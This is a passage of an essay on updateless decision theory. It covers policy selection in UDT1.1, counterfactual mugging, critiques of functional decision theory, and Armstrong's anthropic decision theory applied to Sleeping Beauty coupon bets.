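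- Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. The agent now expects $10 either way, so it might as well return A. But copy 2 goes through the same reasoning and also returns A, and again they get nothing.

The difficulty is that UDT1 has no step at which the agent chooses the two outputs together. Dai's repaired version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. Such a mapping, f, is a policy. In McAllister's notation, the agent calculates

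EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over all combinations of histories E,

and finds the policy f* with the highest total. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f*(X). M no longer takes X at all. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

If the agent values each world separately, and each policy has a definite result in each world, the rule becomes

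V(f) = Σ P(w) × U(f, w), summed over all worlds w.

An updateless agent evaluates a whole policy using its prior P(w), instead of evaluating a single act using the revised probability P(w | E), as in the standard recipe.

The numbered copies have four policies to compare.

| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

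The last two policies tie for first. Because both copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way. Suppose they choose the policy that returns A on 1 and B on 2. Copy 1 then returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

If the copies could not see their numbers, Nesov's constraint would remove the last two rows of the table. Their best policy would then be for each to toss a coin, so that they choose differently half the time and get $5 each on average. Seeing the numbers is therefore worth $5 to each copy, because a policy can then assign them different options. This holds whatever probability either copy would have given to being number 1.

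A defender of UDT1 pointed out that its formula allows an agent to win this game. If the mathematical intuition predicts a win from returning A on input 1 and a loss from returning B, and predicts the opposite on input 2, each copy will choose correctly. A critic called this cheating, since whoever designs such an intuition must already have found the winning policy and built it in. The defender is right about the formula, but the critic's complaint seems fair, because we want a decision theory to find the policy for us.

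Other readers found the problem too easy to be interesting, because people would naturally pair 1 with A and 2 with B, following the usual order. Dai replied that he wanted an algorithm that could handle this problem along with every other one, not an explanation of how a clever person would win. He was showing that such an algorithm can't rely only on the logical connection between the copies' choices.

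Breaking ties in a sensible order would not be enough. In an example from LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should ask for $20 whichever side it sees. But suppose a UDT1 agent assigns probability q to its counterpart asking for $20, regardless of its own choice. Asking for $20 is then worth 20q and asking for $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so the agent asks for $10 if q is below 1/3. It does this on both sides of the coin, so its low estimate of q turns out to be correct. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly. Always asking for $20 is worth $20, always asking for $10 is worth $10, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing.

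The repair works easily only because the copies have the same source code and the same preferences. One commenter imagined that Omega labels the players with a spade and a club instead of numbers. If the players run different programs, they may order the suits differently, so they can't count on breaking the tie in the same way. Dai thought it might be impossible to derive good and fair outcomes for agents with different preferences just from the logical connections between them, since these connections are not always enough even for an agent and its copy.

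The number of policies to compare is also huge. With two possible outputs and 100 possible inputs, there are 2^100, or more than 10^30. Dai described his procedure as a brute-force search only for simplicity. In the comments on his 2009 post, he pictured the ideal S as a giant lookup table made by a designer with unlimited time and computing power. The agent would find the entry for its input in the table. An actual agent would have to approximate the table.

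### How ordinary conditioning returns

An updateless agent never discards a world, but it can still respond to what it observes. One critic objected that a blackjack player wants to know which cards he is holding and has no reason to think about the ones he might have drawn. An updateless player can agree, because his policy has a separate entry for each hand and he looks up the one for the cards he sees. The objection depends on whether that entry tells him to play the hand as an updateful player would.

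*Towards a New Decision Theory* answers this with an urn of five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent receives the list of colours drawn so far as input and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, so a confident mistake lowers its score sharply. The agent's prior gives equal weight to all 10! possible orders of the balls.

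Suppose that the first ball was red. The agent's output for the input "red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, which make up half of the total. Among these, the next ball is red 4/9 of the time. If the agent's output is q, this adds

1/2 × [4/9 × log₂(q) + 5/9 × log₂(1 − q)]

to its average score. The best value of q is 4/9. An updateful agent would have discarded the orders that begin with a white ball and doubled the weight of the rest, which removes the 1/2 at the front but leaves the best q unchanged. The same is true at every later draw, so the best policy is always to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red.

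An agent that always said 1/2 would score −10 over the ten draws. An agent following the best policy scores about −7.98, whatever order the colours appear in. So it benefits from what it sees, even though its prior over the possible orders has not changed.

More generally, when the agent compares outputs for an input X and keeps the rest of the policy fixed, it can ignore the worlds that turn out the same whatever the output is, because they always add the same amount to V(f). It only has to maximise the sum of P(w) × U(f, w) over the worlds that depend on its output for X. If these are exactly the worlds in which it receives X, dividing the sum by the prior probability of receiving X turns every P(w) into P(w | X) and gives the updateful calculation. This division never changes which output is best, so Dai's agent leaves it out.

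In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil (2010) describes when an agent can safely update first and choose afterwards. It can do so if it has only one opportunity to act and the rest of the game is chance. If it has several opportunities but never forgets anything, it can still update, as long as it works backwards from the end of the game. The method can fail if the agent can be in the same state of information twice in one play of the game, like the absent-minded driver. It can also fail if something in the game responds to what the agent *would* do in a situation, even if that situation never arises.

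### Counterfactual mugging

Counterfactual mugging involves a response of this kind. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The agent knows the rules, and Omega now tells it that the coin has landed heads and asks for the money. (Many versions of the story exchange heads and tails.)

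In Dai's program for this problem, the agent starts with $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and takes away $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, the program runs Omega's routine for predicting what S would return on the input "heads" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows.

| Response to "heads" | Balance on heads | Balance on tails | Average |
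|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An updateful agent that has seen heads discards the tails world, compares $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, and refuses. An updateless agent compares $5,050 for paying with $100 for refusing, and pays. It doesn't doubt that the coin landed heads, since "heads" is the input whose entry it looks up. But it can't ignore the tails world, because its balance there also depends on that entry, even though Omega never asks it for money there.

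Paying is the better policy even if Omega's predictions are only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If Omega predicts correctly with probability r, paying is worth 50 + 5,000r on average and refusing is worth 5,100 − 5,000r, so paying is better whenever r is above 0.505.

Some readers disagree with this answer. In the comments on *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, one said that you should keep your $100 because the game is over, and paying can't earn you anything in a branch that did not happen. Another described two exercises in which you submit a program that prints 0 or 1. In the first, printing 1 costs you $100. In the second, printing 1 either gains you $10,000 or costs you $100, with equal probability. He saw no reason why one program had to be right for both, and thought it obvious that more information lets you write a better program.

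Nesov replied that if you can write a program after seeing the coin, you could also have written it beforehand, inside a clause that begins "if the coin lands heads". Whatever you do after heads is therefore part of a policy that we can judge from before the toss. This seems correct, but a sceptic could still ask why someone who has seen heads should judge the policy from there. Paying is ex ante optimal, meaning best as judged before any observation, but by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent knows that it will lose $100 and get nothing back. Many agents who expected such an offer would try to commit in advance, but that does not settle what an agent that made no commitment should do.

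Nesov also compared the problem to trade. Agent A lives in one possible world and agent B in another, and the two worlds are equally likely to be the real one. Each agent can produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other values. Before anyone knows which world is real, each can expect half a unit of what it values if both serve themselves, and one and a half units if both serve each other. When they serve each other, the agent who turns out to exist gives something up and gets nothing in return, just as the agent who sees heads does. The comparison makes paying look less strange, but anyone who rejects one arrangement will probably reject the other for the same reason.

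Threats can have a similar structure without a supernatural predictor. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob steals a small amount anyway. Under standard game theory, Alice should let it go, since carrying out the threat would only cost her more. But suppose a theft costs her $10, revenge costs her $50, and Bob can tell whether she would take revenge. If he always steals from forgiving people and steals from vengeful people one time in ten, being vengeful costs her $6 on average and being forgiving costs her $10. An updateless Alice therefore takes revenge. The example shows that the policy with the best average outcome can require an act that benefits nobody at the time, which some readers may count against the theory.

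### All of the copies, or none

Counterfactual mugging, as Dai wrote it, doesn't involve copies of the agent, but it is closely related to problems that do. AlephNeil suggests replacing Omega's prediction with a second decision by the agent itself. Saying "pay" costs the agent $100 on heads and earns it $10,000 on tails. The agent can't tell which decision it is facing, so it must give the same answer in both, and few people would refuse to pay in this version.

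He argues that the two games are equivalent for decision theory, but only if we accept some strong philosophical claims. One is that there is no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions in the same way. Another is that all the outcomes of a random event really occur, in parallel universes. A reader who rejects these claims can still calculate that paying is worth $5,050, but has less reason to think that the answer to the easy game also applies to the hard one.

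If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the agent might wonder whether it is inside the simulation. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT can then recommend paying too. Suppose the agent assigns probability one half to being in the simulation and cares about the money its answer would earn outside. Its expected gain from paying rather than refusing is then 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. This argument brings back a self-locating probability, and it works only if Omega runs a simulation that the agent could be in. If Omega instead studies the agent's source code and proves what it would do, there may be nobody in the tails world who seems to see the coin land heads. UDT recommends paying in either case, because it requires only that the prediction depend on S.

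UDT can be understood as treating the agent as all of its copies at once. When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can act as if there were no fact about whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and treat herself as being at both wakings until she learns which it is. This revives a method that Dai gave up in 2002 because of a case about amnesiac prisoners. Those prisoners had different interests, but all the instances of S share one utility function over whole histories.

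On the other reading, the agent has no copies, because "you" are the algorithm that produces your decisions, and there is only one of it however many bodies or machines run it. A sorting routine may be running on thousands of computers at once, and it makes little sense to ask which of them the routine itself is on. Likewise, an agent that identifies with its algorithm has no indexical uncertainty, though it may have logical uncertainty about how the histories of the world-programs depend on its outputs.

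The two readings recommend the same acts, and McAllister's formulas don't favour either, but the numbered copies fit the second reading better. Copy 1 knows that it isn't copy 2, so it can no longer think of itself as both, yet it has to follow a policy that covers both. This is natural if the agent is an algorithm, because an algorithm includes its responses to every input. The second reading also handles an Omega who predicts by proof, since it doesn't require us to call a proof a copy of the agent.

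This view is harder to accept for a person than for the agent Dai described, a program that can read its own source code. The woman in Room 2 will feel the needle in her own arm, and it would be odd to tell her that the real decision maker is a piece of mathematics that is also being computed next door. Even Dai's agent has to know which events in the world depend on its output.

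## What the agent must still know about itself

An agent using UDT doesn't need to know which instance of its algorithm it is, but it does need to know which algorithm it is. Dai's agent finds the events that depend on its output by searching each world-program for the places where that program calls S with the input X. This works only if S is the agent's own code. If a careless designer tells it to search for some other program, T, the agent will work out what would follow from each possible output of T and return whichever would have been best for T to return. Even if the agent knows every fact about the world and makes no mistake in its calculations, its output won't have the consequences it calculated.

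### Finding one's own algorithm

A designer can answer that question by building a copy of the code into the program, but people have no such copy. UDT assumes that an agent has its source code and its inputs as strings of symbols, so that its correlations with other agents become well-defined mathematical problems. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai (2023) asks how humans, who have neither, are supposed to reason about such correlations. As far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved this problem.

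One contributor to the discussion suggested that people may have something like unconscious access to their code, because they have an intuitive sense of what kind of mind would count as them. Alternatively, some version of the theory might allow an agent to be uncertain about its own code.

Self-locating uncertainty can return when an agent doesn't know which program is its own. Suppose a world contains two people, one running a program S1 and the other running S2. One of them knows everything about this world, including the text of both programs, but she doesn't know which program is hers. Like Lewis's two gods, she can't find out who she is by learning more facts about the world.

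This can affect what she should do. Suppose she faces counterfactual mugging, and Omega predicts her answer by running S1, as it does for everyone. Her answer affects the prediction only if she is running S1. If she gives that a probability of q, a policy of paying on average gains her 5,000q and costs her 50, so she should pay if q is above 0.01. This q is a self-locating probability, but it concerns which algorithm she is running instead of which room she is in.

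### Two calculators

An agent that can read its own code must also recognise that code in the physical world. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) argues that there may be no fact about which physical processes run the code. The paper criticises functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. FDT tells an agent to choose the best output for its decision function. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes agents under FDT as instantiations of a decision algorithm. When such an agent weighs its options, it imagines the output of every instantiation changing together.

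MacAskill, a philosopher, imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The foreign calculator may add the numbers and output the negative of the sum, in which case it runs a different algorithm from ours. Or people there may use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case it runs the same algorithm and differs only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to interpret their displays. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm, and FDT gives no definite advice.

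A reader replied that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. If a simulation of you answers in French, you can still compare what happens if you both answer "one box" with what happens if you both answer "two boxes". This seems to answer the example itself well. Dai's first proposal already included programs whose output is a fixed function of S's output, and reversing a sign is such a function. The agent doesn't have to decide whether the two algorithms are "the same" to work out that the foreign display will read −7 if its own reads 7.

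The reply doesn't address MacAskill's second point. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if we can map its physical states onto the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in choosing the map, a great many processes will qualify. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever it imagined choosing differently. The AI researcher Abram Demski, who answered MacAskill at length, agreed that a successful account must avoid this result and that doing so is one of the main difficulties.

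Demski added that he already needs facts about which computations are running, both to deal with anthropic uncertainty and to say which organisms are suffering. That gives people who explain minds by computation a reason to expect a solution, but it won't persuade anyone else. He also pointed out that UDT is well defined for single-player games that can be drawn as a tree, with each branching point assigned either to chance or to the player. But whoever draws the tree has already decided which events in the world are the player's choices.

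Some critics think you can tell which instance you are. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the calculator argument and denies that you might be the predictor's simulation. It argues that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and you know that you are. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) disagrees, saying that if your algorithm runs in many places, there is no additional fact about which one is really you.

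UDT doesn't require settling this dispute. An accurate simulation returns the same output as the original, so if the original mentions being conscious, the simulation will too. Anything the original knows by being conscious therefore can't make it choose differently from the simulation.

### Near-copies

So far, the instances have run the same code on the same input. In practice, they are more likely to differ slightly, and then it is not enough to say that the agent is its algorithm.

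Suppose Omega predicts the agent's response in counterfactual mugging by running S on an input that differs from the real one by a single bit. The agent receives "heads 0" and the simulation receives "heads 1", where the digit records whether a lamp flickered. An agent using UDT1, the first version of the theory, considers only the input "heads 0", so it has to estimate what its output on that input implies about the output on "heads 1".

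Let c be the probability that the simulation pays if the agent pays, minus the probability that it pays if the agent refuses. Paying has a higher expected payoff than refusing by 5,000c − 50, which is positive if c is above 0.01. An agent that counts only exact matches as instances of itself will set c to 0 and refuse, while one that ignores the flicker will set c to 1 and pay. The identity of the algorithm doesn't determine which agent is right, because both runs are runs of S.

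UDT1.1 avoids the difficulty by choosing both outputs together. The best choice depends on what the agent knows about the digit. In the third column of the table, the agent knows that it always receives 0 and the simulation always receives 1. In the last column, each run is equally likely to receive 0 or 1.

| Response to "heads 0" | Response to "heads 1" | Average if the digit marks the simulation | Average if the digit is random |
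|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | $5,050 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | Pay | $5,100 | $2,575 |
| Pay | Refuse | $50 | $2,575 |
| Refuse | Refuse | $100 | $100 |

If the digit is random, the agent does best by ignoring it and always paying. If the digit marks the simulation, the agent can save its $100 by refusing only when it sees 0. The agent doesn't have to estimate c in either case.

Differences in code are harder to handle. Suppose a technician has rewritten S in another programming language, tidying it along the way, and Omega runs the new version. The agent can choose a policy for S, but the new program has its own policy. *Towards a New Decision Theory* covers the case where the agent can prove that the two programs agree, either always or on the inputs that matter, so c is 1. If the agent can't prove this, it again has to estimate c. A general method for estimating c would be a theory of logical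 correlation, and no such theory is generally accepted.

Correlations can be much weaker than this. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if she predicts that you will take that box alone and leave behind another $1,000. MacAskill points out that she needn't run anything like your algorithm. She may know only that you are Scottish, and that Scots tend to take one box while the English tend to take both. He thinks FDT would then most naturally treat the connection as merely statistical and take both boxes, even though the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory.

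Demski suggested there could still be a weak logical connection. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps explain how you decide. If you had decided differently, that tenth might have decided differently too. The predictor's statistics would change slightly, though perhaps not enough to change her prediction.

MacAskill also objects that if we gradually made a simple physical process more like a predictor, FDT's advice would have to change suddenly at some point. Several readers replied that this happens in any theory that picks the best option. If one hotel's price slowly rises past another's, at some point you switch hotels. This answers the objection, since in the mugging the advice changes at c = 0.01, where paying and refusing are equally good. The agent's difficulty is finding out what c is.

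To estimate c, the agent has to suppose that S returns an output it may not actually return. S is a mathematical function, so this can mean supposing something mathematically false. MacAskill says that if he tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, he imagines one with no atoms or electrons, which is useless for making decisions. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even the theory's developers admit they lack a satisfactory account of such suppositions. Demski thinks the difficulty would seem damning if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can.

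Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible, since some agents do choose A. This would make the suppositions much easier to understand. However, this is a claim about a centred world, so it would put "I" back into the calculation after UDT had removed it. It would not bring back a probability of being in Room 1 rather than Room 2, because the supposition is about what kind of agent one is.

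### Whose prior, and from when

The prior P(w) covers whole worlds and doesn't single out anyone in them, but it is still somebody's beliefs at some time. In the discussion of *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai stated the idea behind his giant lookup table as the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. A program that follows the rule pays in counterfactual mugging, because paying had the highest expected utility for the creator when he wrote the code. The rule therefore refers to a particular person at a particular time, the creator at the time of writing.

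Both can matter. Let t be the prior probability of tails. A policy of paying gains $10,000t on average and costs $100(1 − t), so it is worthwhile if t is above 1/101. Suppose one programmer writes an updateless agent before the toss, when t is 1/2. Another writes one after glimpsing the coin, when she is 99.5% sure it landed heads, so t is 0.005. With that prior, paying gains $50 on average and costs $99.50, so her agent refuses. Both agents now see heads and agree on every fact about the world, but only the first pays.

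The agent can use its prior without having a belief about itself. The prior is a list of numbers in its code, and the agent doesn't have to think of the list as "my prior". The phrase is indexical only for someone who has to use it to find the prior. A person who decides to become updateless has to do this, because nobody has written her prior down. She could choose the beliefs she had at birth, but it isn't clear that she had any about coins or predictors. If she chooses the beliefs she has today, she is picking out the prior with the word "today", which is also indexical.

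Suppose Omega plays the mugging game with two coins. It tossed one on Monday, which the agent saw land heads, and will toss the other on Friday. If she has been updateless since before Monday, she pays whenever a coin lands heads. If she becomes updateless on Wednesday and takes that day's beliefs as her prior, that prior gives no chance that Monday's coin landed tails. She then refuses to pay for Monday's coin but pays if Friday's lands heads. Demski defines success for UDT as getting the highest expected value according to its own prior, and by that standard neither policy is a mistake.

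The starting date also matters in MacAskill's best-known example against FDT. You must take one of two boxes. The Right box costs $100. The Left box is free, but if a predictor expected you to take Right, she put a bomb in Left that will burn you to death if you take it. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. Under FDT, you should still take Left, while under CDT and EDT you should take Right.

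Demski replied that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of reliably putting agents into it, and that this supplies the prior. Judged from before the agent enters the problem, a policy of taking Left almost certainly saves $100. Another commenter suggested that somebody who had made no commitment could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, count only copies who had also reached that point, and then take Right. So UDT can give either answer. Demski's principle works well for an invented problem, because the inventor can say how agents get into it. It is less clear what the principle implies for a person's whole life, which nobody set up as a decision problem.

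Other theories that choose policies face the same question. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a causal theory of this kind and has to explain where in time a policy is located. The agent in this theory doesn't condition on observations made during its lifetime. Barnett argues that this is necessary for dealing properly with predictors and helps the agent give reliable assurances.

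Choosing a date wouldn't show which prior is correct. In the 2023 discussion, Dai said that a "subjective/arbitrary" choice of prior would be unsatisfying in a related theory, and the theory's developer replied that the prior clearly is subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in universes that are typical by that prior, and no prior is best in every universe.

### Could the weights depend on the decision?

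The absent-minded driver's probability of being at the first junction depended on how likely he was to continue, so he couldn't fix it first and then use it to choose. One LessWrong contributor argued that an agent that identifies with its algorithm has no indexical uncertainty, and another then asked whether UDT could have the driver's problem too. UDT also maximises a weighted sum, but its weights are on worlds, and the agent is supposed to settle them before it decides.

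UDT avoids the driver's problem because it evaluates whole trips, as he did in the bar, rather than individual visits to junctions. But the agent's beliefs about what will happen must still depend on the policy it is considering.

The other contributor replied that trouble arises when the agent knows too much about its own decision. If it can already prove that it will refuse to pay, then "I pay" contradicts something it knows, and anything follows from a contradiction. It could then prove that paying leads to disaster, and refuse for that reason.

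Some versions of UDT prevent this with a trick called "playing chicken with the universe", in which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will never find such a proof, so it has to remain uncertain about what it will decide. But as the same contributor suggested, this seems to be logical uncertainty about an algorithm's output, not uncertainty about where the agent is.

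### Acting on the policy

The agent may have found its algorithm, its prior and the best policy, but one of its instances still has to act in a particular room. Perry's argument about the shopper seems to apply here. Suppose the rooms are numbered, and the best policy is for the woman in Room 2 to press button C. It seems she could know this and still not press C until she thought "I am in Room 2".

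McAllister's description of UDT1.1 suggests how an agent could do without that thought. The algorithm already has its policy, f*, when X arrives, and it only has to return f*(X). Neither the policy nor the step that applies it has to refer to anyone. The program receives X as a calculator receives a keystroke, and it doesn't also need to believe that it has received X. If the number 2 is visible from the room, it is part of X. The output then moves whichever arm the program controls.

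In *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever (2013) argue that action in general doesn't require "I" thoughts. According to a review of the book, they hold that Perry proved only that an explanation of action may become false if we replace an indexical in it with another expression. Other puzzles about belief have this feature without involving indexicals.

Cappelen and Dever develop the argument further in *Action without the First Person Perspective* (2017). François is about to be shot and ducks under a table. The usual explanation includes his beliefs "I am François" and "I am about to be shot". They think a shorter explanation can be complete: he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if he ducks under the table, so François ducks.

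A bystander could have the same beliefs as François and also want him to live, so Cappelen and Dever need to explain why François is the one who ducks. They answer that each agent has an inventory of actions he can perform. An agent acts when he notices that one of his intentions matches something in his inventory, and otherwise the intention has no effect. François's ducking is in François's inventory but not in the bystander's. They offer this as a proof that action could work without "I" thoughts, not as a claim about how human action does work.

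François may need to know that he is François to notice the match, but Cappelen and Dever have other examples in which nobody has to notice a match. In one, a helpful god sees what François believes and wants, and sends him under the table. In another, a demigod's intentions come true only if they concern beer. Electric shocks teach her to stop forming intentions about biscuits, though she never has a belief about the limits of her powers. Dai's agent is in a similar position, except that the god's role is filled by an engineer, who connects the program's output to a particular arm.

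This seems enough to show that a program can carry out a policy without any belief about where it is, but it is less clear that the program would be acting intentionally. *Indexicals* (2017) argues against Cappelen and Dever that an intentional action is a possible conclusion of practical reasoning, and that the content of such a conclusion must include an indexical. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez also defends essential indexicals by asking what it takes to reconstruct an agent's practical reasoning, according to Cappelen and Dever's review of his *Understanding 'I'*. UDT can leave this dispute open because it is a theory of which output is best, not of what makes an output an intentional action.

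A person who wants to follow UDT may have more trouble than a program, particularly with time. In *Temporal indexicals are essential*, Morgan thinks it is still an open question whether explanations of intentional action need "I", but that they clearly need "now". The absent-minded driver shows why this is plausible. He doesn't have to know which junction he has reached to continue with probability 2/3, but he does have to remember his policy and realise that he is at a junction now. A program doesn't need that thought because it runs when its input arrives.

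With UDT, an agent therefore doesn't need to assign a probability to being one run rather than another when the same code receives the same input. It must still know which code is its own, how other programs vary with it, and whose beliefs to start from, and its output must be connected to the correct arm. A designer might settle all of this for a program in advance, so that the program never has to identify itself. Nobody has done this for human beings, so a person would have to answer at least some of these questions herself before applying the theory.

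## Sleeping Beauty and betting among copies

Suppose an updateless Sleeping Beauty has settled which algorithm she runs and which prior to start from. She can then choose a policy using that prior, in which heads has probability 1/2, without taking a side in the dispute between halfers and thirders. But she also needs to know how much she cares about what happens to her at the other waking, which the usual version of the puzzle doesn't specify.

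In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a revision of his 2011 paper, Armstrong (2017) sets probabilities aside and asks only what Beauty should do. He presents anthropic decision theory (ADT) as UDT applied to anthropic problems. In *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, he adds that the updateless approach needs fewer and more natural assumptions in these problems than UDT does as a whole. ADT uses only what halfers and thirders already agree on, such as the fairness of the coin, the copies being identical, and Beauty's own utility function.

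### The price of a coupon

Every time Beauty wakes, a machine offers to sell her, for £x, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She gets one offer if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. What is the most she should pay?

Suppose that she is devoted to some cause and will give it all her winnings. On Sunday, she can work out that she will make the same decision at every waking, since she can't tell them apart. If she buys, the cause loses x on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails. The expected gain is

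1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she should buy at any price up to about 67p. The calculation is the same if she cares about her own total welfare across wakings.

Now suppose that she thinks of the Monday and Tuesday wakings as two people, and cares about their average welfare. On tails, each of them gains 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x. The expected gain is

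1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x,

and she should buy only when x is below 1/2. At a price of 60p, buying is worth 10p to the Beauty who adds and costs 10p to the Beauty who averages. They have the same prior and the same evidence, and they agree about every fact of the experiment.

Beauty makes these calculations on Sunday but has to act on them after she wakes. Armstrong relies here on a principle he calls anthropic diachronic consistency, under which an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. For example, she might make a public promise or put money in escrow. Beauty can bind both her Monday and Tuesday copies on Sunday, but the Monday copy can't bind the Tuesday one because the drug will erase her memory of the commitment.

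In the incubator variant, nobody exists before the toss to make a commitment. Armstrong therefore adds a principle of irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, if two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way, however the problems came about. A newly created person should then do whatever an original Beauty would have wanted her copies to do. To support this, he imagines that Beauty has lost all her memories from before Monday and can buy them back for just long enough to decide about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay anything for them.

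This principle is easier to reject than the first because it treats a plan from before the toss as authoritative even when nobody existed then to make it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay in favour of keeping self-locating beliefs, argues that a loss certain from an earlier point of view doesn't matter to someone who never had that point of view. The coupon result is therefore better supported for Beauty, who existed on Sunday, than for the people in the incubator.

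### Why the old answers look like values

The two prices, 2/3 and 1/2, are the probabilities that thirders and halfers give to tails. To see why, let P be the probability of tails and let k be the number of times Beauty counts the result of buying on tails. The highest price worth paying is the x at which

P × k × (1 − x) = (1 − P) × x.

Setting P = 1/2 and k = 2 gives x = 2/3, and so does setting P = 2/3 and k = 1. A Beauty who thinks tails is twice as likely as heads will therefore buy the same coupons as one who thinks the two are equally likely but that tails matters twice as much. The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies a world's prior by the number of observers in it, while someone who adds up welfare counts a benefit once for each observer who receives it. The product of probability and value is the same whichever of the two includes the number of observers.

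If P and k both account for the second waking, Beauty counts it twice. With P = 2/3 and k = 2, her highest price rises to 4/5. She would then buy at 75p, although judging from Sunday she would expect to lose money for her cause at that price. Armstrong notes that an evidential decision theorist using the self-sampling assumption (SSA) generally acts like a causal decision theorist using SIA. Beauty's bets therefore needn't reveal her probabilities, as Bostrom warned about the clones.

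Averaging even shares SSA's problem with reference classes. Suppose she cares about the average welfare of a population that includes K people outside the experiment. Buying on tails adds 2(1 − x)/(K + 2) to the average and buying on heads takes away x/(K + 1), so her highest price is

x = 2(K + 1)/(3K + 4).

This is 1/2 when K is 0, about 0.65 when K is 10, and very close to 2/3 when K is large. It equals the probability SSA gives to tails if the reference class includes the same K people. The choice of reference class, which seemed arbitrary as a question about evidence, is now a question about whom Beauty cares for, a familiar problem for anyone who wants to maximise average welfare.

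### Selfish copies

The people in the incubator may be selfish and not care about each other. To model this, Armstrong calls the two possible women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, only one of them exists, and it is equally likely to be either. On tails, both exist. He distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so she doesn't care what Snow White pays in a world without Beauty. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but if only one woman exists, she cares about that woman, whichever she is.

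| World | Prior probability | Value of buying if physically selfish | Value of buying if psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |

The physically selfish Beauty should pay up to 2/3, like the Beauty who adds, and the psychologically selfish one should pay up to 1/2, like the Beauty who averages. So the most a selfish Beauty should pay depends on which kind of selfishness she has. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept.

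Diachronic consistency doesn't cover these women, since each wants the money for herself. Armstrong uses a third principle, irrelevant inside details. If two situations offer the same possible combinations of decisions, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should decide the same way in both. Identical women can't decide differently, so the only possible combinations are that every woman who exists buys or none does. Armstrong calls such decisions linked.

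A causal decision theorist could object that one woman's purchase doesn't cause the other's. Armstrong suggests treating the principle as a deal that every selfish agent would like all the others to follow. That reply seems weak, because wanting everyone else to follow a rule isn't a reason to follow it yourself. The physically selfish calculation also has a weakness, because it includes a world in which Beauty doesn't exist, and Armstrong admits it is unclear whether a person can choose as if she didn't know she existed.

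Armstrong extends the theory to agents who are not identical. A linking is any restriction on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if they make it true by believing it. If two identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe they will choose alike, they will both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, they will both defect, which makes it false. An ADT agent looks for self-confirming linkings and adopts them with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

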